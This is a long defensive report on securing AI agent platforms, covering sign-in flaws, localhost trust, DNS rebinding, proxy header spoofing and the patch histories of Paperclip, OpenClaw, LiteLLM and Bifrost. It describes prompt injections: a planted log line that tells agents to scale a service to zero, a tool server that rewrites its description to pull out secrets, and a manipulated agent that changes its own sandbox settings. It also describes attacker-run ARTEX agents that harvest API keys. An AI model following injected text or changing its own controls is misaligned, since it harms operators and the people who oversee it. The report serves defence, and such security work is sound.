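# Securing platforms that host and orchestrate AI agents: authentication, isolation and patching

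## What an agent platform is made of and who might attack it

An agent platform is server software that configures, starts and supervises AI agents and connects them to tools and data. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent as "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. A language model receives a goal, then repeatedly picks a tool and reads the result until it reaches the goal or gives up. The platform stores the agents' settings and keys, starts the agents when work arrives, and records what they did.

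Paperclip and OpenClaw are open-source agent platforms. Paperclip organizes agents into "companies" with tasks and budgets. OpenClaw gives a person or team an assistant that takes messages and can run shell commands on their machines. An operator is whoever runs an installation of a platform, and a provider is an operator that runs it as a service for customers. A tenant is a customer, team or company whose agents and data share a platform with others. Operators and tenants direct the platform through its control interface, which may be a web page, an API, a command-line client or a socket.

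Authentication establishes who is making each request to that interface, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform the action. According to Paperclip's *Authentication* page, for example, a caller with a valid key who asks for another company's data is refused, because the key proves only the caller's identity.

### One task, from goal to stored result

Suppose a developer uses the control interface to ask an agent to repair a failing test in a code repository. The browser sends a session cookie with the request. A script would send an API key instead. Paperclip accepts four credentials: the browser session, a "board" key for people's scripts, a long-lived key for an agent, and a short-lived token for a single run. The server treats each request as coming from whatever identity its credential resolves to. In local mode, Paperclip requires no credential and treats every request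 as the operator's own.

The server keeps an agent's configuration in its database. The configuration specifies which program to start and the arguments, folder and environment variables to use. Ideally it contains only references to secrets. According to Paperclip's *Secrets* page, the platform by default encrypts the secrets with a master key stored in a file on the same machine. One optional setting, the installation-wide key for a model provider, stays in plain text. The server trusts its database and will later act on whatever configuration it finds there.

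The agent lies dormant between runs. Paperclip's *Agents* page lists a schedule, a mention, an assignment and a manual start as triggers for a run. The server then hands the configuration to an execution adapter, which trusts it completely and turns it into a running process or container. As Paperclip describes the sequence, the adapter starts the agent program with a prompt and environment variables, and the agent then calls the platform's API to collect its task. At launch, the server decrypts the secrets and places them in the new process's environment as plain text, along with the platform token, which Paperclip limits to that agent and that run.

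A secret in an agent's environment stays readable for the whole run, even when the agent has no use for it, and the platform has no record of when the agent reads it. Paperclip's *Agents can request secrets only when they need them* (July 2026) announced an alternative in which the agent requests an approved secret through the API and the platform logs the request. Operators have to turn this option on for each secret.

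An agent calls a model either directly, with the provider's key, or through an AI gateway, a server that holds the provider keys and routes requests to model providers. LiteLLM is a widely known gateway. An agent that uses a gateway holds only a substitute key, which LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* page calls a virtual key. The administrator issues virtual keys with a master key. This setup keeps the provider keys away from the agents but stores them all in one place. LiteLLM encrypts provider keys in its database, but if the operator sets no separate encryption key, it uses the master key, so the same string both administers the gateway and decrypts the provider keys. Logged requests and responses, and cached prompts, stay in plain text, so an attacker who copies the database may get much of what the agents read and wrote, even without the key. The gateway accepts requests from any caller with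 a valid virtual key, and the agent acts on whatever the model returns.

The agent reads the test and edits the code through tool servers, programs that offer agents actions or data, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The repository's tool server usually holds its own repository credential. The agent and the server trust each other. The agent reads the server's tool descriptions and results in the same stream of text as its instructions, and the server accepts the agent's requests, often with no way to tell which person is behind them. The protocol does not inherently carry that information, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*, so a server with wide rights may give everyone the same access. According to the MCP project's security guidance, a tool server running on the agent's own machine has the same privileges as the program that started it.

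When the agent exits, the adapter captures its output, calculates the cost, and extracts the session state that the next run will start from. Many agents also keep longer-term memory, which the next run trusts even where it is false. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can retain a corrupted premise long after its source is gone. The repository, meanwhile, has logged a change under the tool server's credential. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), written for the identity-security company Oasis Security, says that for agents generally, the target system's logs show the final credential but not the user, the agent or the task.

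### Why configuration amounts to code

Layani found several vulnerabilities in Paperclip. The accompanying technical report derives them from one rule: if someone can add an agent that uses a local execution adapter and then start it, they can run commands with the same operating-system privileges as the Paperclip server.

The rule follows from what the adapter normally does. According to Paperclip's *Process* page, the process adapter "runs an arbitrary command on the same machine as Paperclip". Only the command is required; arguments, working folder and environment variables are optional. Waking the agent runs whatever these fields specify. Layani does not count this as a flaw, since operators want their agents to run commands. The flaw arises when an unauthorized person can set those fields. Paperclip's web form marks the process adapter "Coming soon" and does not let users select it,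 but this gives no protection because the API and the import function both accept it.

Paperclip's import feature shows how easily designers overlook the equivalence. A user can load a whole company from a bundle of text files, which looks like uploading data. Layani compares such a file to a Dockerfile or a Kubernetes manifest, which determines the programs a container or a cluster runs. One import request can create a tenant, define an agent inside it, select an adapter on the host and supply the command. In versions before 2026.416.0, an attacker could register through open sign-up and use import to gain full remote code execution, the ability to run commands of their choice on another machine. Those commands had the same access as the server's account, which could include source repositories, local credentials, the secrets of running agents and internal services. With the default secret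 store, the attacker could normally read the master key too, because the server has to read it.

Taking over an ordinary web application's settings gives an attacker less control than taking over an agent platform's. An attacker who takes over an online shop's settings page can change prices, read customers' records and lock out the staff, but usually needs a second flaw to run commands on the server, because no setting contains a command. Build servers and sites whose administrators can install plugins are older exceptions, and careful operators have long guarded them more closely. Agent platforms belong with these exceptions. Paperclip's documentation calls the product a "control plane, not execution plane" that does not run agents itself. That is true when the adapter calls an agent on another machine, but with the process adapter, the agent runs as a child process of the server.

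The same equivalence appears in other products. MCP's guidance warns that an attacker can hide a malicious startup command in a client's configuration. It requires clients that offer one-click installation of local tool servers to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells operators to treat anyone who can modify the platform's configuration as a trusted operator.

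That last rule causes problems when the agent can modify the configuration itself. Agents are open to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. OpenClaw gave its agents a tool for changing settings, which was meant to refuse changes to a list of protected ones. The GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) entry from April describes gaps in that protection that let a manipulated model change the sandbox policy, sign-in settings and tool-server configuration. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published in May, traces the problem to the list, which was maintained by hand and had not kept up as the software gained settings. It adds that the unsafe changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw's developers replaced the list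 of protected settings with a list of allowed ones, so agents can now change only a few named settings.

Advisories like these carry standard labels. A CVE number publicly identifies a known vulnerability; Paperclip's import flaw is CVE-2026-41679. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. The import flaw scored 10.0. Neither label shows whether anyone has used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation in its KEV catalog, and federal civilian agencies must prioritize those entries. A working demonstration is not evidence of active exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) record includes an assessment from 23 April 2026 that notes a proof of concept, an attack that can run automatically, and total technical impact.

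### Five attackers

An outsider on the network has no account and needs only to reach the control interface. Anyone with the server's address could exploit the import flaw, for example. The platform's sign-in is nearly the only defense against this attacker. How the model behaves hardly matters, because the outsider can supply their own agent.

A low-privilege user or another tenant has a valid account but wants more access than it allows. They can probe the API for a missing permission check, or ask an agent with broader rights to act for them. According to OpenClaw's documentation, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use those tools, so OpenClaw supports one operator or one mutually trusting team per installation. The documentation describes most failures as cases where someone messaged the bot "and the bot did what they asked."

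Other attackers work without touching the platform, by planting text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, a support ticket, or an email with hidden instructions to forward the inbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), describes an attacker who controls one program in a cluster. The program writes a log line with instructions for any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If an agent obeys, it uses its own legitimate credentials. Planted text may also influence code that the agent writes and runs, or stay in its memory and affect later sessions.

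A malicious tool server has an advantage over an attacker who plants text, because the agent consults the server by design and sends it data. The server may have been harmless when the operator approved it. In another of Podala Narasimha's cases, a server approved months earlier rewrites its tool description so that the agent reads a configuration secret and passes it back as a parameter. Schneider doubts that many users inspect what an update changed. A tool server can also attack the client program directly. During sign-in, it supplies web addresses for the client to fetch, and MCP's guidance warns that one of them may point to the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that provides the machine's cloud credentials.

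Finally, an agent can do harm with no attacker present. For example, it might repeatedly restart a failing service when the real fault is in a database the service depends on, making the outage worse each time. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. No incident counts support this judgment, but the reasoning is plausible, and it justifies limiting how often an agent may act even where everyone involved is honest.

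### Granting the attacker the agent

Podala Narasimha's design assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls which tools the agent calls from then on and every argument it passes to them. The design therefore treats the model, the agent process, anything the agent has read, and any code it generates as untrusted. OpenClaw's documentation similarly advises operators to decide who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume throughout that the model can be manipulated.

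A control that the agent enforces, such as an instruction in its prompt, therefore does not count as protection. Checks have to run outside the agent process, at a gateway or at the system the agent acts on. They have to cover arguments as well as tool names, because scaling a service to three copies and scaling it to zero use the same tool. Under this design, the gateway refuses the call in the log-line attack, and the cluster's own interface refuses it if the gateway is misconfigured. An agent acting for a user should have no more authority than that user. Credentials belong with the tool servers, since an agent cannot leak a secret it never sees. The common practice of putting secrets in the agent's environment exposes them to any attacker who controls the agent.

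The paper acknowledges the approach's drawbacks. Blocking outbound traffic breaks tools that fetch documentation, and approvals slow repairs and tire the people who give them. An agent controlled by an attacker can still write a misleading summary or propose a subtly harmful change within its permissions, and then only a careful reviewer can stop it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attack success or overhead, so the case for the design rests on reasoning about its structure. The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of that reasoning, noting that an injection that does little in a tightly sandboxed agent could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. But it doubts that fixed controls alone can balance security against usefulness, and would add classifiers that flag likely attacks. Podala Narasimha would allow such filters as an extra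 precaution but would not rely on them.

A larger gap is that Podala Narasimha's list of adversaries leaves out outsiders who attack the control interface. The list covers planted text, hostile tool servers, hostile generated code, low-privilege insiders and honest mistakes, and the design assumes that the gateway, policy engines and identity provider can be trusted. Paperclip's import flaw was in the platform's own permission checks, the kind of component that the design has to trust. An operator who stops trusting the agent depends even more on the platform's sign-in and permission checks.

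## Signing in to control interfaces reachable over a network

A server can judge who sent a request only by the evidence that arrives with it. On agent platforms, this is usually a password followed by a session cookie, a statement from a single sign-on service, an API key, or a client certificate. Each establishes something different about the caller and can fail in different ways. In 2026, attackers often did not need to defeat any of them, because the platform required none or accepted a key printed in its setup guide.

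### What each sign-in method proves

A correct password shows only that the caller knows it. The caller may not be its owner, since people reuse passwords, pick guessable ones and type them into fake sign-in pages. After checking the password, the server issues a session cookie, a random value that the browser sends with every later request, and the server then identifies the caller by the cookie alone. A second factor, such as a hardware key or a code from a phone, protects only the sign-in, so an attacker who later copies the cookie needs neither the password nor the second factor.

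With single sign-on, an identity provider, usually the company's central directory, checks who a person is and sends the platform a signed statement of their identity. The platform verifies the signature and opens a session. The company can then require a second factor in one place, and closing a departing employee's central account also stops new sign-ins to the platform. But the platform relies on the provider's statement to identify the person, so sign-in is secure only if the platform checks the signature. Alum (2026), in *Kong CVE-2026-14917*, describes a failure of that check in Kong Gateway, a server that companies place in front of their APIs. Its plugin for SAML, a common single sign-on standard, could accept unsigned statements when signature validation was off, which let an attacker pose as an administrator.

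An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and it proves only that the sender has the string. Keys leak because programs keep them in files, and people copy the files. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that a configuration file committed to a public code repository on 27 May 2026 contained the master key to the agent platform of the company that develops LiteLLM. The staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed the second factor, so it does not ask for it again even before sensitive changes. On 21 October the attacker published a version of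 LiteLLM containing malware that steals credentials. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

The code that checks keys can also be wrong, and a platform with several entrances needs a working check at each one. LiteLLM had separate sign-in code for its MCP endpoint, the address through which callers reach tool servers. That code had to accept both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens meant for outside services such as GitHub. Shriki (2026) found in *Off Guard*, a report for Wiz, that when a token failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as an outside token and opened a session anyway, so any string would work. The flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is in the KEV catalog, and Wiz saw attackers use it against its decoy servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP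 Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected.

In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and proves it holds the matching private key by signing part of the connection's opening exchange. The private key never crosses the network, so a fake site cannot collect it as it could a password or an API key. An attacker can still copy the key file from a poorly protected machine. If a proxy checks the certificate and passes the caller's name to the platform in a plain header, anyone who can reach the platform directly can forge that header. Certificates also tend to identify a machine, not the person using it, so they suit programs better than administrators.

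### Sign-in turned off by default

In May 2026 Microsoft published findings from Defender for Cloud, its product for monitoring customers' cloud systems. Microsoft calls a service an "exploitable misconfiguration" if it is reachable from the internet and has weak or missing sign-in or permission checks. More than half of the attacks Microsoft recorded on cloud-native workloads, including AI applications, began with a misconfiguration.

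In Microsoft's data, 15% of remote MCP servers gave callers without credentials access to sensitive internal data and operations. These callers could reach tools such as ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. MCP supports authorization but does not enforce it, and these servers carried out requests with their own permissions instead of the caller's. Microsoft does not report how many servers the percentage is based on, and its customers are not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence about MCP servers in general. It does suggest that the problem is common even in organizations with a security product monitoring their systems.

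The worst case Microsoft described was Mage AI, an open-source platform for data and AI pipelines. By default, its official installation package for Kubernetes put the web interface on the internet with no sign-in. Anyone who reached the interface could run shell commands with rights close to those of a cluster administrator, enough to control every program in the cluster. Microsoft found attackers exploiting such installations. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI's developers turned sign-in on by default.

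Bifrost, an open-source AI gateway, had a similar default. Its management API requires no credentials unless the operator turns sign-in on, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). Callers can use the API to register a tool server that runs on the gateway's machine, and specify the command that starts it. In versions before 2.1.0, Bifrost ran that command immediately, even when the caller had no credentials. The flaw, CVE-2026-90898, has a CVSS score of 9.8. An attacker who exploited it could also take the provider keys.

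Version 2.1.0 refuses such a registration from a caller who has not signed in. Version 2.0.0 still allows it and fixed only a related flaw. JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes that related flaw, which let a caller without credentials register a plugin by its web address and have the gateway download it. Both flaws arose because sign-in was off by default, so an operator who upgrades should still turn it on. For those who cannot upgrade, the workaround is to turn on sign-in with strong credentials and keep the management API off untrusted networks. JFrog advises treating any gateway that ran exposed without sign-in as compromised, and replacing its virtual keys and provider keys. As of 22 September, neither flaw was in the KEV catalog.

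Leaving sign-in off by default is easier to understand in Bifrost's plain program, which accepts management requests only from its own machine. The official Docker image accepts them from any network interface, which makes the same default dangerous, because an operator who publishes the container's port also exposes the management interface without sign-in. The same could happen with two other products in Microsoft's report: kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio. By default, both are off the public internet but require no credentials. Microsoft was able to read the API keys of AI services in plain text on an exposed AutoGen Studio.

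### The example key in LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM's setup guide uses the string "sk-1234" as its example master key. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 gateways in February 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example key. In 191 of the 294, the operator had set no key at all, so the gateway would have accepted any string. The other 103, about 3.4% of the total, still used the guide's key.

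Many gateways ran without a key because the master key was both the administrator's credential and the switch that turned authentication on. If the key was missing, perhaps because of a misspelled variable name in a deployment file, the gateway started anyway and treated every caller as an administrator. Legitimate users would notice nothing wrong because their requests would still go through. Version 1.82.0-stable removed the automatic administrator rights. The upgrade does not protect gateways that use the example value as their key, because authentication is already on and the key is public. Their operators have to change the key, which they can do without upgrading.

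LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope". There is a case for this position because the operator controls the installation, and a comment in the guide tells readers to replace the example key with a long random value before real use. But nearly one in ten operators in Wiz's scan had not followed that advice, and the developers could have prevented the mistake. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports Wiz's finding that Docker Compose and pip installations still come with the example key.

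The policy also affects how severe other flaws look. LiteLLM let administrators submit Python code for filtering requests, and Wiz found that this code could take over the gateway's container with root privileges (CVE-2026-59821). LiteLLM's advisory rates the flaw 2.1 (low) because an attacker needs a highly privileged account, but anyone on the internet can use such an account if the administrator's key is "sk-1234". In Wiz's tests, the same key could also be used to reach the machine's cloud credentials.

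A second scan in August 2026 found more than 85,000 LiteLLM instances, 28 times as many as in February. According to Wiz, most of them appear to be test systems or honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. A honeypot may accept the example key on purpose, and a test system may hold no keys worth stealing, so the August total is a poor basis for estimating what percentage of real operators accept the key or how many more companies use LiteLLM. Wiz's 9.6% is from February, and no newer figure exists. If the February sample also contained decoys, the true share among real gateways was probably lower.

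### Accounts that anyone can create

A sign-in check offers little protection if strangers can register. Exploiting Paperclip's import flaw required an account, but anyone could create one through open sign-up. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes the same combination in Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. A signed-in user could add a tool server with a command of their choice, and Bisheng would run the command (CVE-2026-33224). The attacker must authenticate, but because registration is open, they can quickly create an account.

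Automated attackers can act in less than a minute. The FBI alert *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, dated 5 December 2026, lists the creation of account names within seconds as a possible sign of attacks that use ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents for breaking into systems.

Many services email new users a link and keep the account inactive until the user opens it. This shows that the user controls the mailbox. It slows down scripted sign-ups but doesn't stop an attacker who has a working email address. Verification matters most when the operator restricts registration to addresses at the company's own domain, because without it anyone could register by entering such an address.

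An unfinished installation is the most dangerous form of open registration, because some server software makes the first visitor the administrator. If the operator puts the software online before completing the setup, that visitor may be an attacker. Attackers look for such installations. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported in November that decoy servers had captured the working memory of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents had mistaken the decoys for their model provider and sent them everything they would have sent to a model.

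Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that, according to the records, the agents searched for LiteLLM, Dify, Open WebUI and similar software, extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. Their methods included claiming unfinished installations, opening management pages that had no sign-in and trying default credentials such as LiteLLM's example key. The models that searched for more keys were then billed to the stolen ones. The records describe work against "hundreds of targets", but they are the attackers' own notes, so they are better evidence of what the agents looked for than of how often they succeeded.

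### What counts of exposed platforms measure

Security companies regularly publish counts of agent platforms on the internet, and their totals for the same product can differ twentyfold. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* counted over 900 OpenClaw control interfaces under another of the product's names, Clawdbot. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published in February by the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io, counted about 17,590. The difference in name explains little of the gap, since roughly 12,000 of Hunt.io's results were also called Clawdbot. The rest must come from differences in date, scanning data or the definition of an exposed interface.

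Hunt.io ran several searches on its own data, which makes the effect of the method visible:

| What the search matched | Ports searched | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the control page | All | 17,590 |
| Title of the control page | Default port only | 8,258 |
| Pattern of the response headers | Two default ports | 8,260 |
| Names of the page's script and style files | Two default ports | 8,164 to 8,206 |
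| Headers with the changing parts removed | Two default ports | 7,130 |
| Contents of the page | Two default ports | 6,801 to 6,839 |

On the default port, searching by title and searching by headers find almost the same number of interfaces. The large difference arises because more than half of the interfaces answered on other ports, mostly the standard web ports 80 and 443. The title search also lists each combination of address and port separately, so an installation that answers on both 80 and 443 can appear twice.

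*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes all of these installations as vulnerable, but its method cannot establish that. A page title shows only that the software responded, not which version is running or whether it requires a password. Wiz's February scan is stronger evidence because it tested whether each gateway accepted a particular key, but it could not show whether a gateway held anything valuable or whether an attacker had already accessed it.

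Internet scans also miss every installation on a private network. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) cites a count of over 1,600 ARTEX consoles on the public internet and warns that the total is probably much higher because others are behind firewalls. Such counts are most useful for tracking one product over time with the same method, provided that decoys do not flood the results as they did in August. An individual operator benefits more from scanning their own addresses than from any of these counts.

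### Closing the gaps

Developers can prevent both the missing key and the example key by having the installer generate a random secret and making the server refuse to start without one. The setup guide can then show the command that creates a key instead of a key that readers might copy. Pasting a generated key once is a small inconvenience, even for people who only want to try the software on a laptop, and the Bifrost case shows how easily software built for one machine ends up on a network. A program inside a container cannot reliably detect who can reach it, so requiring the secret everywhere is safer than requiring it only when the program detects exposure.

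Administrators should sign in through single sign-on with a second factor, because anyone who can change an agent's configuration can usually run commands on the server. Most operators will also want one local emergency account for when the identity provider is down. It should have a long random password and trigger an alert whenever someone uses it. Administrator API keys work without a second factor, so operators should issue few of them, give them expiry dates and revoke a leaked key before cleaning up the file that exposed it.

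Registration should be by invitation. If it has to stay open, the platform should verify each new user's email address and prevent new accounts from creating agents or adding tool servers. The server can print a one-time setup code in its log so that only someone with access to the machine can create the first administrator account.

Limits on sign-in attempts protect passwords that people choose. They do nothing against the example key, which works on the first try. They also add little protection to a random key, because at a million guesses a second an attacker would need about 5 × 10^24 years to try half the possible values of a key with 128 random bits. Limits are worth having at every sign-in point that accepts passwords, and they should count failures per account as well as per network address, because attackers can spread their guesses over many addresses.

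An authenticating proxy is a server that checks callers before it forwards anything to the platform. It helps most with software whose own sign-in is weak or missing, but only if it covers the API, the sockets and any MCP endpoint as well as the web page, and the platform refuses connections that don't come from the proxy. Otherwise, an attacker who finds the platform's own port can bypass the proxy.

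The operator can check this with a scan from a machine outside the company's network and without its VPN. The scan should cover every port, not only the platform's defaults, because other services on the machine can also be exposed. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* reports on a LiteLLM server that attackers used to mine cryptocurrency. Its remote-administration port was open to the whole internet. For each service that responds to the scan, the operator should try to read the settings without credentials, and then with the example credentials from the manual. The results are valid only until the deployment changes.

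Putting the interface on a private network, reachable only through a VPN, keeps out strangers who find targets through search engines. It does not stop anyone already inside, such as an attacker with a stolen VPN password or an employee's infected laptop, or a colleague who should not have administrator rights. The agents are usually inside too, and one that follows a planted instruction can send requests to a control interface that requires no credentials. On a private cluster running kagent with its defaults, any program that can reach the service can ask an agent to start a privileged workload. Microsoft advises operators to require authentication for internal AI services and tool endpoints as well. A private address also does not help when a proxy relays outside requests in a form that the platform treats as local. In GPUStack, which manages graphics processors for AI models, a proxy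 on the same machine gave any caller administrator rights, and Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) reports that the flaw is in the KEV catalog.

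## Control interfaces that trust local requests

Software that treats local requests differently usually recognizes them by the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost. Traffic to this address never leaves the machine, so a server that listens only on this address accepts connections only from programs on the same computer.

Developers trust such connections because a password seems to add only inconvenience. A laptop usually has one user, and anyone who can already run programs on it can probably read the platform's files too. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* points out that OpenClaw's command-line client, companion app and web dashboard all connect from localhost. OpenClaw therefore automatically approved new devices that connected from there. Paperclip's local mode, the default for development, goes further and gives every request administrator rights.

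But the address shows only that some program on the machine opened the connection, not on whose behalf. Browsers and reverse proxies routinely open local connections for strangers.

### A web page in the user's browser

A browser runs code from every site its user visits, and the same-origin policy keeps those sites apart. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port. A page can normally read responses only from its own origin, so a page from an attacker's site cannot read what a service on localhost returns. However, the policy compares host names, and the owner of a name controls which network addresses it resolves to. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* presents DNS rebinding as a way around the policy, in which the attacker keeps the name but changes the address it resolves to.

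Layani demonstrated the attack on Paperclip's local mode (GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7, CVSS 9.6):

1. A developer opens a page on the attacker's site. The site's name leads to two addresses, the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1, and the browser loads the page from the attacker's server.
2. That server stops responding. When the page sends its next request to its own site, the browser tries the other address and reaches Paperclip on the developer's machine.
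3. The name has not changed, and neither has the port, because the attacker served the page on Paperclip's default port. The browser therefore lets the page read Paperclip's responses.
4. Paperclip treats the request as the administrator's because it arrived over loopback. The request's Host header, where the browser puts the name of the site it is contacting, contains the attacker's site name, but local mode did not check it.
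5. The page imports a company containing an agent with a process adapter and wakes the agent, which runs the attacker's command with the developer's privileges.

The attacker needed no cookie or key, and the developer only had to open the page. Versions before 0.3.1 are affected. Paperclip's maintainers fixed the flaw by checking the Host header in local mode too, so the server rejects a request that carries the attacker's site name before it reaches the API. They also tightened imports, for example by sending newly imported agents through the company's approval process if the company has one. The flaw received a CVE number on 21 August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087* (2026) entry lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4.

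OpenClaw required a token even from local callers, but attackers could steal it through the browser. The control page stored the token in the browser and could take the address of the gateway, the server it controls, from the link that opened the page. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the page saved the new address, connected to it without asking the user, and sent the token in its first message. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting a user to open a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway.

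If the installation was on the internet, the attacker could then sign in. The attacker could not reach a local installation directly, so depthfirst's researcher went through the victim's browser again, this time with a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. Browsers do not apply the same-origin policy to WebSockets. They state the page's site in an Origin header and rely on the server to refuse unwanted sites, but OpenClaw's server did not check the header. The attacker's page could therefore connect to the gateway on localhost and present the stolen token. Since the token carried administrator rights, the page could use the ordinary API to turn off confirmation prompts and move command execution out of its container and onto the host, without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

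GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) entry scores the flaw 8.8 and notes that it affects even installations that listen only on loopback. That setting blocks connections from other machines. It could not have stopped either attack, because the browser that connected to the platform was on the victim's own machine both times. OpenClaw's token also left through an outbound connection, which the setting does not restrict.

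In version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's developers added a prompt that asks the user before the page connects to a new gateway. The prompt blocks the silent leak but does not stop other websites from opening a WebSocket to the gateway. Later updates added checks on the Origin header, according to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*. Oasis Security found that a website could do harm through such a connection even without a stolen token, because OpenClaw did not limit password guesses from localhost. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* reports that the developers patched this flaw within 24 hours and that users should run version 2026.2.25 or later.

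An upgrade does not cancel a leaked token. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) advises users to replace their tokens and credentials if they visited untrusted sites while running a vulnerable version. When the university published its notice on 4 February, it knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

### A reverse proxy on the same machine

A reverse proxy accepts requests from outside and passes them to a server behind it. Operators often add one to provide encryption or a public web address. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the platform, it connects to the platform over loopback, so every request it forwards arrives with 127.0.0.1 as its source address.

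ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on a community documentation site, describes this problem in OpenClaw. The gateway automatically approved connections from 127.0.0.1, so when it ran behind a proxy such as nginx or Caddy, anyone on the internet could connect without signing in. A careful operator could create this exposure by binding the platform to loopback and putting a well-tested web server in front of it. An SSH tunnel that ends on the platform's machine has the same effect.

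Proxies usually report the original caller's address in a header, commonly X-Forwarded-For. Any caller can write this header, so the operator has to list the proxies that the platform should trust. In OpenClaw, this list is the trustedProxies setting. When a connection comes from a listed proxy, the platform takes the caller's address from the header. Otherwise, it ignores the header and uses the address of the connection itself.

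If the operator lists a whole network range as trusted proxies, every machine in that range can claim to be forwarding a local request. Many proxies also add the caller's address to the end of an existing forwarding header and keep what the caller wrote there. A platform that reads the first entry may find a forged 127.0.0.1, so it should read from the end, skipping only the proxies it trusts. If a trusted proxy sends no forwarding header, the platform should treat the request as coming from outside.

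### A Host header that the caller controls

Checking the Host header works against DNS rebinding because the browser sets the header and a page's code cannot change it. Other programs can send any Host value, so a server that treats "localhost" in this header as proof of a local caller will also trust a remote script that sends the same value.

Starlette, a Python framework for web services, had a less obvious problem with the Host header (CVE-2026-48710). LiteLLM runs on FastAPI, a popular framework built on Starlette. An HTTP request gives the path in its first line and the site's name in the Host header. According to X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette*, Starlette used the path from the first line to choose which function to run. It also rebuilt the full web address by joining the Host header and the path, without checking that the header contained a valid name.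 A caller could add characters to the header that changed the path in the rebuilt address. In X41 D-Sec's example, the caller requests /foo, but the path in the rebuilt address is /abc.

This matters when an application uses the rebuilt address to decide whether a request needs sign-in. If that address matches a public page, the check lets the request through, and Starlette then runs the protected function. LiteLLM's sign-in code worked this way. LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection* confirms that a crafted header could make the gateway treat a protected management route as public.

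A second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let attackers who got past sign-in run commands. LiteLLM lets users test a tool server before saving it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) entry explains that the two test endpoints accepted a complete configuration, including the command that starts the tool server, and ran that command on the gateway's machine. Any valid key was enough, even one with few rights. The flaw's severity score was 9.9. Saving a tool server already required an administrator, and GCVE's *GHSA-v4p8-mg3p-g94g* record shows that version 1.83.7 extended this requirement to testing.

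Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed on 1 June that an attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands without credentials. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* rates the combination 10.0 and advises upgrading to LiteLLM 1.83.7 or later and Starlette 1.0.1 or later. The original advisories show that upgrading to LiteLLM 1.83.7 alone is not enough. That version was out by 8 May, and Starlette's developers did not release 1.0.1 until 21 May, so LiteLLM 1.83.7 cannot have included the Starlette fix. LiteLLM's sign-in code also kept using the rebuilt address until version 1.84.0. An operator who installed 1.83.7 to close the command flaw may therefore still have the sign-in bypass. LiteLLM's developers later corrected other places in the gateway that relied on the rebuilt address, so the safest choices are the latest release or one with those corrections,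 such as 1.84.3, 1.85.2 or 1.86.2.

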